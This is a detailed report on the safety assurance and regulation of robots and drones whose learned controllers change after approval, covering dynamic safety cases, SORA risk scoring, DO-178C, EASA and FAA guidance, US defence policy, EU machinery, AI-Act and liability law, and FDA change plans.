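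In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a driverless car. They show that if the log records that the monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, claims about its reliability can be dangerously optimistic, even when the assessor tries to use the data cautiously. They describe a log that includes the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions for every decision.

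An intervention also hides what would have happened without it. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary, so engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from the data. Similarly, if the fallback takes over and rescues a drone, the operator cannot count that crash-free hour as evidence that the learned controller is safe.

### Safety cases that change with the robot

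The safety argument for a robot whose function changes may be valid on the day of approval but not later. In a traditional safety case, engineers complete the argument before the system enters service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides by Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), describes the view behind this practice, which is that if operation forces engineers to update the argument, it was invalid to begin with. That view is reasonable for a machine that stays the same.

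Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). A dynamic safety case keeps checking during operation whether the assumptions made during design still hold. They motivated the idea with an aviation example and set out its principles and life cycle, but left its formal basis for later work. In 2023, NASA's record of a talk by Denney and colleagues still described extending safety cases to operational updates as ongoing work.

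A safety case can also be built from connected modules, so that a change in one part affects less of the argument. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines such modules with checks on assumptions during operation. For the gripper, one module could cover the arm and another the fingers. A new batch of silicone would then require another review of the finger module, and of the arm module only if the two share an assumption, such as the gripper's weight.

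*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes ENTRUST, a method for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers collect evidence about the controller, its functions and its decisions to adapt, and combine this evidence in one argument. The paper reports evaluations on systems from different fields. But ENTRUST assumes that the system under control and its requirements are correct. It could therefore help justify a drone's choice between verified settings, but it would not establish that the propellers still produce the expected thrust or that a softened robotic finger still grips safely.

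Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a process that covers design, operation and later changes:

1. Engineers link each claim in the safety case to the model, test or monitor that supports it, and estimate the cost of producing the evidence again.
2. In service, monitors check the assumptions and track confidence in the claims. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, such as 95%, the claim reopens.
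3. After a change, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. They decide which evidence to renew first, according to its cost and its importance for safety. Software can rerun cheap checks, while people review the most serious claims.

The team carried out only the design stage, for an illustrative robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. Its software rewrites part of the safety case when the PRISM model checker's results change, but engineers still have to link a second checker's results by hand. A learning robot would depend most on the stages for operation and later changes, which the paper does not demonstrate.

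Automatic rewriting is useful because safety case maintenance is mostly manual, costly and error-prone, and engineers tend to overestimate how much a change affects, according to a survey the team cites. But a rewritten argument is only as accurate as the models behind it. If the silicone has softened and the model still describes new fingers, the software will base its argument on properties the gripper no longer has. In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues still listed combining different kinds of evidence and certifying systems throughout their life among the open research challenges.

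### Continuous certification or frozen versions

The alternative to continuous certification is to freeze the robot and approve each new version separately. Freezing lets evidence accumulate for each version. If the operator of twenty identical robots installs an update every day, each version gathers 480 hours of operation, enough to support a claimed failure rate of one in 160 hours. If each version stays in service for 30 days, it gathers 14,400 hours, enough to support a rate of one in 4,800. Freezing also gives an outside assessor a fixed system to examine.

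A robot's body changes even when its software is frozen. Silicone softens and propellers chip, so a soft gripper needs regular reassessment whether or not its software is frozen. Freezing a drone's controller may make the drone less safe if it can no longer compensate for wear. Long approval cycles can also keep robots running with a known fault while the corrected version awaits approval.

A less obvious weakness of continuous certification is that small increases in the failure rate can accumulate undetected. Suppose each weekly update can raise the failure rate by up to 5% without tests detecting it. After a year, the rate could be more than twelve times the original (1.05⁵²). Even if the maker is 99% confident each week that the new version is no worse than the last, the chance that all 52 updates were no worse is only 59%, if the errors are independent. The maker should therefore compare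 each version with both the previous version and the one the assessor originally approved.

Staged release offers a compromise. Salako and Muhammad cite an approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which the operator limits the risk at first, uses the safe operation so far to support a prediction for a limited period ahead, and relaxes the restrictions as evidence grows. If only two of the twenty robots run a new version, a bad version endangers people near two robots instead of twenty, but gathering 3,000 hours of operation takes about 62 days of nonstop work instead of just over six.

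With present methods, full continuous certification is hard to justify for a drone whose entire controller keeps learning. Nobody has demonstrated a safety case that stays valid as the controller changes, and the drone that Ren and colleagues flew would have changed many times before an assessor could gather useful evidence about any one version. It is more practical to approve a small range of settings as a single version, let the drone adapt within that range, and freeze everything else until the next approval. The operator would still have to check regularly that the motors, propellers and fallback match the assumptions behind that approval.

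## Getting a learning drone or drone swarm approved

A company that wants to fly a learning drone over a city has to persuade an aviation authority that the drone is safe. In the EU, national authorities authorise drone flights, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes the guidance and checks designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is responsible in the US and the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in the UK. EASA and the FAA are still working out how to approve machine learning in aircraft, so the company has to combine ordinary drone rules with unfinished guidance on learned controllers. How much evidence it needs depends first on where the drone will fly.

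### Scoring the flight with SORA

In the EU and the UK, a drone operator needs an operational authorisation for flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but not risky enough to require airliner-style certification. The operator normally supports the application with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has used its own edition, UK SORA, since April 2025. The scores below follow version 2.5 of the JARUS method.

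Suppose the drone is 80 cm wide, has a top speed of 20 m/s and delivers parcels out of its pilot's sight in a district with 4,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk score, which depends on its size, its top speed and how many people live below, is 5. The company can subtract a point by showing that most people in the district are indoors, under roofs the drone could not break through. A well-tested parachute lowers the score by another point, to 3.

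The air risk class runs from a to d and reflects the chance of meeting an aircraft with people on board. A low flight over a city in uncontrolled airspace starts in class c. The company may get this lowered to b if it can show that helicopters and light aircraft rarely use the airspace. The two results together give an assurance level from I to VI:

| Final ground risk | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
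|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

In class c, the drone is at level IV with or without its parachute. In class b, the parachute lowers it from level III to level II. The company should therefore first reduce the air risk from class c to class b.

The level determines how strictly the company must meet a list of safety objectives for design, maintenance, crew training and emergencies. The company can declare that it meets some objectives, but it needs supporting evidence for others, and for the strictest an outside body must check that evidence. In the EU, EASA normally verifies a drone's design at level IV, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the kind of approval that airliners have.

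Each level also corresponds roughly to a tolerable rate of losing control, about one loss in 100 flight hours at level II and one in 10,000 at level IV. The company would need about 300 hours without a loss of control to demonstrate the level II rate with 95% confidence through flight testing alone, and about 30,000 hours for level IV. Twenty identical drones flying eight hours a day would take about 188 days to reach 30,000 hours, and their hours can be added together only if they all keep the same controller.

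Learning can also invalidate the score. A drone of this size that learned to fly faster than 25 m/s would move up a column in the ground risk table and gain a point, so the company should fix the top speed outside the part that learns. The parachute needs a trigger that does not rely on the learned controller. SORA also requires containment, meaning the drone must not stray into neighbouring areas where a crash could do more harm. At the stricter containment levels, engineers must follow a recognised standard for any software whose errors could take the drone out of its area. A simple boundary monitor with its own way of ending the flight can meet such a standard much more easily than a neural network.

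An operator in the EU or the UK has to apply for an updated authorisation if the operation or its safety measures change significantly. This rule is easier to apply to a new route or a heavier parcel than to a drone that learns. The operator of a learning drone should therefore agree with the authority beforehand which changes in the controller count as significant, for example any that take its learned weights outside the tested limit.

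### Why DO-178C fits a neural network badly

The usual standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, publishes as ED-12C. Engineers first grade the software by how much harm its failure could cause. They write high-level requirements, refine them into detailed ones and write code to meet those. Then they trace every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that no test reached may be a sign of a missing test or a function that nobody asked for.

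A small flight controller with 20 inputs, two layers of 64 artificial neurons and four outputs has 5,764 adjustable numbers, but its program is only a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative results with zero. Engineers can trace those loops to a requirement such as "calculate the output of the network", and a few seconds of flight will run nearly every line. Code coverage close to 100% therefore shows that the arithmetic works, but whether the drone stays upright in a gust depends on the 5,764 numbers, and nobody can trace any one of them to a requirement.

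The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that existing practices do not address assurance requirements for the data-driven part of machine learning. The agency's *Technical Discipline* web page concludes that assuring the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. The standards body SAE International reached a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that explains why engineers cannot reliably apply existing standards to AI.

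DO-178C allows engineers to treat some data separately from the code, with its own requirements. This works when a number has a physical meaning. For example, testers can check the requirement "The roll gain shall stay between 0.8 and 1.4" at both ends of the range. It could also work for a drone that adjusts 100 weights under a shared cap, because the requirement can set the cap and testers can fly the drone at the 200 extremes. It does not work for the thousands of frozen weights in the rest of the network. In a drone of this design, the small part that keeps learning may therefore be easier to fit into DO-178C than the rest of the network.

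### What EASA and the FAA have written about learning

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning gives guidance for Level 1 applications, which assist a person, and Level 2 applications, which work together with a person. The guidance covers models that engineers train beforehand and freeze at the time of approval, so it does not cover a controller that keeps learning in service.

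EASA followed this in November 2025 with its first proposal for actual rules, NPA 2025-07. EASA presents it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act and expected to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a report on the news site Aviación al Día, describes the proposal as covering Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven systems, including supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Until that work is complete, a drone company can use the specifications to get an idea of what EASA will want, but it has no finished route to approval.

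The example drone may not fit EASA's guidance even when its learning is frozen. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data. Engineers often train flight controllers by reinforcement learning instead, where a simulated drone tries actions and receives a score for the results. The controller also corrects the drone's attitude hundreds of times a second, which is too fast for a person to collaborate with it. The company should settle both points with EASA before it designs its tests.

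The US FAA first released its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. The roadmap describes AI as a new challenge because it acquires its abilities by learning. One guiding principle in the FAA's slides about the roadmap (FAA, 2024) is to distinguish learned AI from learning AI. The reason, quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, is that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken its original safety profile.

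Under the ban on personifying AI, the roadmap makes the designer and the developer, "not the AI itself", responsible for meeting the requirements. A company cannot excuse a crash by saying that the drone taught itself the manoeuvre, so it has a strong interest in limiting what the drone can learn, whatever the regulator permits.

The roadmap classes both the drone that adjusts 100 weights and the drone that changes its whole controller as learning systems, although the first is far easier to test. An American applicant with the first kind has to argue that its drone is easier to test, and should do so early. In 2024, Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a path to certification early in development. The agency expected to be directly involved in such projects because they are novel.

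Both authorities would benefit from a technical standard that fills the gap left by DO-178C. SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. Slides from that August by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, but the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*, listed a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An applicant should treat the standard as a draft until SAE or EUROCAE lists a published edition, and ask the authority which version it will accept.

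### One person, many drones

SORA's ground risk table uses the size and speed of a single drone, and its target rates are per flight hour. Flying ten drones at once does not change the score, but the group accumulates ten flight hours over the city every hour. At a rate of one loss of control per 10,000 flight hours, a single drone flying eight hours a day would lose control about once every three and a half years, and a group of ten about once every four months. The figure for the group assumes that the drones fail independently, which is doubtful for identical drones flying close together.

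The supervisor's ability to help several drones at once is also a limit. Suppose that each drone needs help for two minutes in every two hours, and one person supervises twenty. When a drone needs help, there is a 27% chance that at least one of the other nineteen is already being helped (1 − (59/60)¹⁹). The chance is higher in a sudden gust, when many drones may need help at the same moment. An application for one person to supervise twenty drones should therefore include trials in which several drones need help at once.

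In the EU and the UK, the operator of a swarm normally needs an individual authorisation. SORA has no separate score for emergent behaviour, so the operator must submit the results of its group trials as evidence for the objectives on design, crew workload and emergencies.

US drone law currently centres on the individual pilot. Under Part 107, the FAA's rule for small commercial drones, a person may fly only one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that flights beyond the pilot's view also need an individual waiver, and that the proposed Part 108 would replace this with a regular route. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* says the proposal would move responsibility from the pilot to the organisation, which would run a safety management system and answer for maintenance and oversight. That suits a swarm better, since no pilot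 controls each drone by hand. But a safety management system covers how a company is run, and even a well-run company may not know how its drones will behave as a group.

Part 108 was also late. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3 December 2026 that the final rule was still under federal review, four days before its statutory deadline. A company that needed to fly before the rule took effect had to keep using waivers.

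An American swarm operator also has to watch hardware rules. The Federal Communications Commission, which authorises radio equipment, proposed in July 2026 to ban the import and marketing of foreign-made "military-grade" drones. Holland & Knight's *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace* (2026) notes that the proposed definition of "military-grade" includes swarming drones. If such a ban forced an operator to change supplier, it would have to repeat its group trials.

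### When a weapon changes after fielding

US defence policy deals with changes that occur in service more explicitly than the civil drone rules do. The main text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) (Directive 3000.09). It covers weapons that can select and engage targets and weapons that automate only part of that process, but not unarmed drones. Most weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding.

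All weapons covered by the directive must undergo realistic testing, and this has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". The directive does not mention swarms here, but a developer of armed swarming drones could hardly meet this requirement by testing one drone at a time. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, changes lead to further work:

1. Testers check that the change has not degraded any critical safety feature, using automated tools such as simulation where feasible.
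2. They look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or a list of variables, that describes the status of the system.
3. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests, as the Pentagon's test director requires.
4. If the possible moves between states have changed, the whole system may have to repeat its operational tests.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Before the weapon is fielded, the officials must also verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use.

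The directive does not explain how to apply these steps to a weapon that learns in flight. How they apply depends on what counts as an operating state. If the variables that define a state include the learned weights, every update creates a new state to test, and the testing never ends. If they include only modes such as "searching", "returning" and "fallback", a dangerous change in the weights might escape the second step because it creates no new state. A sensible reading would treat a tested range of weights as one state and any weights outside it as a new one. A separate Department of Defense manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems does name adaptive algorithms in its scope.

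On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update is meant to account for AI's rapidly evolving capabilities, according to an Associated Press report carried in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The requirements described here come from the 2023 text, so a developer has to check whether a newer version has replaced it.

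Officials may also fail to follow policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey concerned a 2021 memo on responsible AI rather than the directive, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Still, the three officials should have known, because monitoring needs sensors and data links that are hard to add later.

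### Should regulators allow only frozen systems?

Freezing the controller gives an assessor something fixed to examine and makes accidents easier to investigate. When one drone crashes, investigators can reproduce the flight and warn everyone who operates the same type. If each drone learns separately, investigators learn little about the others from one crash. Responsibility is also clearer with a frozen controller, because the developer chose and tested everything it can do, whereas a learning drone picks up some of its behaviour from the streets and weather its operator happened to fly in.

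The benefits of learning in flight may also be smaller than they seem. The frozen controller that Wada and colleagues at Bristol trained on varied simulations coped with several changes to the drone's body. A company can also collect flight data, retrain the controller on the ground and submit a new frozen version, and so get most of the long-term benefits of learning in flight. On the F-15, learning worsened some pilots' ratings in the damaged conditions it was meant to help with.

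The argument against freezing the controller is that motors still wear and winds still change. In strong wind, Neural-Fly's adapting drone followed its path much more closely than leading alternatives did. This matters to the people below because a drone blown off course can hit a building. Retraining on the ground does not help a drone that meets a new wind or loses part of a propeller during a delivery.

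Military users further object that an enemy adapts too. *DOD Policy Ignores Machine Learning*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, argues that Directive 3000.09 demands extensive testing after any software change and so keeps machine learning out of defence software. This overstates the 2023 text, which calls for "appropriate" testing and for proof that developers can reprogram a weapon rapidly. But rapid reprogramming is of little use if the tests that follow take months.

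A strict ban on learning would also be hard to define. The drone described earlier estimates the weight of its parcel by adding up its speed errors over time, a method called integral control that ordinary autopilots have used for decades. Its estimate changes throughout the flight and depends on those past errors. If "learning" means any number that adapts in flight, a ban would therefore ground ordinary drones. Restricting the ban to neural networks would forbid a capped correction with 100 weights but allow a self-adjusting gain like the one on the X-15.

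Regulators could avoid this problem by asking whether the applicant has tested the whole range over which the controller can change, and whether something outside the controller enforces that range. Integral control with a limit passes. A small set of capped weights can also pass if the applicant has tested how fast the weights change. A controller that can rewrite all its weights fails, so for flights over people the applicant should freeze the weights before take-off and let the controller learn only in simulation or over a closed test site.

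## Product law for robots that change after sale

The soft gripper and the cloakroom swarm don't need a permit from an aviation authority. In the EU, the maker of such a machine usually assesses it without outside help, signs a declaration that it meets the law and puts the CE mark on it. The maker also has to know what the law requires if the machine later changes.

The main rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer. An online grocer that combines an arm, a gripper and a controller into a picking robot therefore has a manufacturer's duties even if it never sells the robot. The regulation exempts machines designed for research and temporary laboratory use, so a swarm can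 be exempt in a university arena but not at a public event.

### Learning and outside assessment

The regulation sets special duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the phrase. Cristal Standards (2025) points out on its company blog that the phrase might cover only machines that keep learning after sale, or also those with models that engineers train and then freeze. Most machine learning in products uses frozen models.

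The wording favours the narrower reading. The maker has to consider hazards that, at the time of sale, are foreseeable as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, and a frozen model does not evolve after that. However, a type of machine can be listed for outside assessment because of uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and a frozen neural network can be as hard to assess as one that keeps learning. A maker who relies on a frozen network for safety should settle the point early with a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU country to carry out these assessments.

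Outside assessment by a notified body is compulsory only if the self-evolving part both uses machine learning and performs a safety function. A part performs a safety function if it helps protect against a risk and its failure could increase that risk. The notified body may examine a sample machine, approve the maker's quality system or check each unit. If the learning system is built into a larger machine, the compulsory assessment covers only the learning system.

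A gripper that learns how hard to squeeze a strawberry does not need assessment by a notified body for that learning, because controlling the grip does not protect people. If the robot also has a learning camera system that stops the arm when a hand comes near, a notified body must assess that system. Sensors that detect people but do not learn are on a second list, and their makers can avoid a notified body only by following official standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

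These rules are lenient towards swarms. If people wrote the robots' control rules and no machine learning is involved, the maker may assess the whole swarm without an outside assessor, however unpredictable the group's behaviour. Robots that evolve their own behaviour trees might also avoid outside assessment, as long as a fixed part of the program performs all the safety functions. In the frisbee experiment, the fixed branch above the evolved tree prevents collisions, and could then also exempt the maker from outside assessment. But the maker could not use this argument if the robots relied on the evolved tree to keep away from the fire exit.

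### What the machine must do in service

The Machinery Regulation forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the operator or the machine makes them, including while the machine learns. This applies regardless of who carries out the assessment. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

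The gripper's maker could define the task as moving groceries from storage crates to delivery crates, and the space as the volume above them. If the robot learned to push crates aside to reach an item, it would be acting outside its task even if nobody was in danger. A narrow definition makes breaches easy to detect, but it rules out useful behaviour that nobody foresaw.

Self-evolving machines must record data on the decisions of their safety software and keep it for a year. A cloakroom robot that logged 100 bytes about its speed limit ten times a second, eight hours a day, would fill the 2 GB of storage in its specification in 69 days, so it would have to send its records elsewhere or log only changes. The maker of any machine, self-evolving or not, must also enable a five-year record of safety software versions and interventions.

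Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must clearly communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. A single robot can signal that it is about to turn left, but a swarm has no central plan to communicate, so an operator who knows each robot's planned action may still not foresee a jam.

Wear comes under different provisions. Materials must withstand fatigue and ageing in the conditions the maker foresees, and where appropriate the instructions must name the parts that wear and the criteria for replacing them. For a silicone finger, a cycle count or a limit on extra bending would be an adequate criterion, but "replace when worn" would be a poor one. If the gripper handles unwrapped food, its surfaces must also be smooth and free of crevices that could harbour organic material. A finger with fatigue cracks may therefore break hygiene rules while it can still grip. The regulation exempts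 the surfaces of disposable parts from the smoothness rule, so a maker could sell the fingers as disposable.

### One machine made of many robots

The regulation's definition of machinery includes a group of machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole towards the same end. A cloakroom swarm probably fits this definition because its robots share a program and a purpose, even though it has no central controller. If so, the maker has to assess the risks from the robots' interactions as well as those from each robot.

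The swarm's emergency stop must be able to stop every robot whose continued operation may be dangerous. The robots can exchange data only within 5 metres, so a stop signal may have to pass from robot to robot. A lost radio connection must not create a hazard, so each robot has to enter a safe state on its own when it loses contact. The emergency stop must also not create new risks, and it may trigger protective movements where necessary. This gives the maker a legal basis for sending robots out of the fire exit zone before they halt.

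Technical standards offer less help with groups of robots. If a maker follows a standard that the EU has listed for the regulation, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Abeywickrama and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the main robot standards, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots, cover individual robots but not hazards that arise at the level of the swarm. ISO revised ISO 10218 in 2025, after their review. Where no listed standard covers a hazard such as a blocked exit, the maker has to justify the design with its own evidence, for example an AERoS safety case.

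Soft grippers had no industry standard of their own in 2023, according to Abeywickrama and colleagues. Standards for rigid robots supplied some vocabulary and guidance on safe speeds and forces. ASTM formed subcommittee F45.05 in 2022 to develop ways of evaluating soft robotic manipulation. Shared test methods would let a grocer compare two grippers fairly, but measuring grip does not determine how much wear is acceptable.

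### When a change makes someone else the manufacturer

A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for it, including a new conformity assessment. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Dealing with that risk must also require either new protective devices that force a change to the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

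Suppose the maker has approved the use of up to 40 robots in the cloakroom and the operator sends out 60. The maker did not plan for the extra robots, which make a blocked exit more likely. If the solution is a beacon at the exit that requires changes to the robots' safety program, the operator has probably become the manufacturer of the modified swarm. The operator has not become the manufacturer if two extra staff can keep the exit clear, although it is still using the swarm outside its instructions.

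The rule also refers to a person who "carries out" the modification. When a robot learns a new behaviour by itself, nobody has carried out a modification in the ordinary sense. On a plain reading, then, the operator does not become the manufacturer just because the robot learned in its building. The original maker had to foresee the robot's evolution and prevent hazardous changes. But an operator who deliberately trains the robot for another job has carried out a modification.

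A maker that declares it foresees every possible change needs an equally broad risk assessment, because the assessment has to cover the hazards of the robot's intended evolution. But when no notified body is involved, nobody outside the company checks the assessment before the sale.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a more explicit rule for systems that continue to learn. A high-risk AI system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but under Article 43(4), changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The provider must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a gripper that drops a few jars might learn to avoid jars, collect no more data on them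 and never correct its mistake. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when the AI Act's high-risk rules apply and how the Act treats machinery. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation may apply for about 18 months before these requirements do.

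The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, accuracy, quality systems, logs, monitoring and incident reports, so the duty to control feedback loops should return in some form. Article 43 is not among the listed rules, so makers of grippers and swarms cannot count on its rule about changes fixed in advance and have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, the Omnibus in principle spares manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act.

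Some learning robots will fall outside the high-risk category. AI in a product is high-risk under this route only if the AI is a safety component or the product itself, and the product requires third-party assessment. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for convenience or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The failure of a learned route planner for the cloakroom could do so, since bad routes can block an exit. But if the planner performs no safety function under the Machinery Regulation, it does not trigger third-party assessment, and so it probably falls outside the high-risk rules.

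Soft medical robots differ because the AI Act still applies directly to medical devices. From August 2028, the maker of a surgical robot that keeps learning could rely on Article 43(4). The Omnibus also lets makers keep selling a type of high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the rules apply, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether learning in service can count as a design change.

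### Planned changes to medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise future changes to a medical device when it authorises the device. Congress wrote this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in 2022. Under the FDA's guidance for devices with AI, a plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

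In such a plan, the maker of the wrist-rehabilitation actuator that Libby and colleagues tested could ask to retrain the pressure controller on data from more patients, and promise to release each version only if the bending error on a fixed set of test actuators stayed below 5%. The maker would also have to test each new version on worn actuators. Extending the treatment to knees would be a new use, so it would need a new application.

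This kind of plan works best for separate versions that the maker tests before release. It is harder to write for a device that adapts to each patient at home, because the protocol has to cover the learning procedure and the range of settings the device can reach. As with a learning drone, this is realistic only if that range is small enough to test.

### Liability when a learned change causes harm

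The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

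Makers can usually defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. They cannot use that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. A maker that collects data from its grippers and sends out retrained software every month therefore keeps much of the risk.

Courts also presume that a product is defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. If a picking robot learned to reach outside its movement space and struck a worker, the breach would support the worker's claim. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so a guest could claim for a torn jacket, but a grocer could not claim for its own crushed raspberries.

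Learning can extend the period of liability too. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the period restarts after a substantial modification. According to the preamble, this includes modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. Under the Machinery Regulation, by contrast, the duties for modified machines depend on a person carrying out the change.

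### Which changes can be approved in advance

The laws differ in what a maker gains by planning a change, and in who checks the plan.

| Law | Changes a maker can settle in advance | Who checks them beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Changes that the maker foresaw or planned, if they cannot lead to a hazardous situation | The maker, or a notified body if a learning part performs a safety function |
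| AI Act, where it applies directly | Changes to a learning system that the provider fixed at the first assessment | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product |
| FDA change plan | Specific changes, with agreed tests, within the intended use | The FDA |
| Product Liability Directive | None; a court looks at the product after harm has occurred | Nobody |

The FDA's arrangement gives the maker the most certainty, because a regulator has accepted both the change and its tests. The Machinery Regulation gives the maker more freedom but less protection, because an authority may decide after an accident that a change the maker treated as foreseen was hazardous. Even a plan that satisfied every safety regulator would not prevent a liability claim.

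### A change plan for the gripper

The grocer's technical documentation could still include an FDA-style plan showing which changes the grocer foresaw and how it controls them. In this draft, the pressure and force limits come from the requirements by Abeywickrama and colleagues, and the other figures are illustrative.

| Change | Permitted while | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fingers soften | Their curve at a fixed pressure stays within 2% of the baseline | Camera test every week | A technician replaces both fingers |
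| The software learns a new pressure for an item | Pressure stays between 21 and 28 kilopascals, and force on a dummy egg stays within 2 N | Relief valve that the software cannot override; dummy egg every shift and after each change | The robot stops picking fragile items |
| The maker supplies a new batch of fingers | Silicone, mould and share of recycled material are the same | Leak, curve, burst and life-cycle tests on a sample | The maker holds back the batch |
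| The grocer adds an item | The item belongs to a tested class and weighs no more than 200 g | 93 grasps with at most one failure | A person picks the item |

Some changes fall outside the plan and need a new risk assessment. These include a faster arm, a larger share of recycled silicone, work beside people without a barrier, and any learned system that protects people. The plan should also name the person who can approve a change, and it should require a record of the software version and the age of each finger.

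The force check is necessary because the pressure limits alone do not protect the egg. If grip force rises in proportion to pressure, a finger that presses with 1.6 N at 21 kilopascals presses with about 2.1 N at 28, which is too much force even though the pressure is still permitted. Softening makes this worse, so two changes that each pass their own check can fail when combined. The dummy egg test therefore has to use the fingers currently on the robot.

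Most of this table goes beyond what the Machinery Regulation would require, because broken eggs don't injure people. The relief valve, the arm's speed and the barrier matter most for the safety of people nearby. But a grocer that protects its eggs by recording how the robot's fingers age will also notice when a finger is about to burst.

### Who is responsible for what a robot learns

In a paper in *AI & Society*, Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives argue that calling highly automated machines "autonomous" is misleading at best. The TAS Functionality Node, to which all three belonged, summarises the paper. Their example is the killer robot from the *Terminator* films, which adapts, makes decisions and changes its function. Someone else sets its goals and limits, so it lacks the freedom of choice that autonomy implies. In their view, calling a machine autonomous treats it as a moral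 agent that people can hold responsible. Since nobody can fine or jail a computer, they want language that leaves responsibility with the people who design, develop and operate it.

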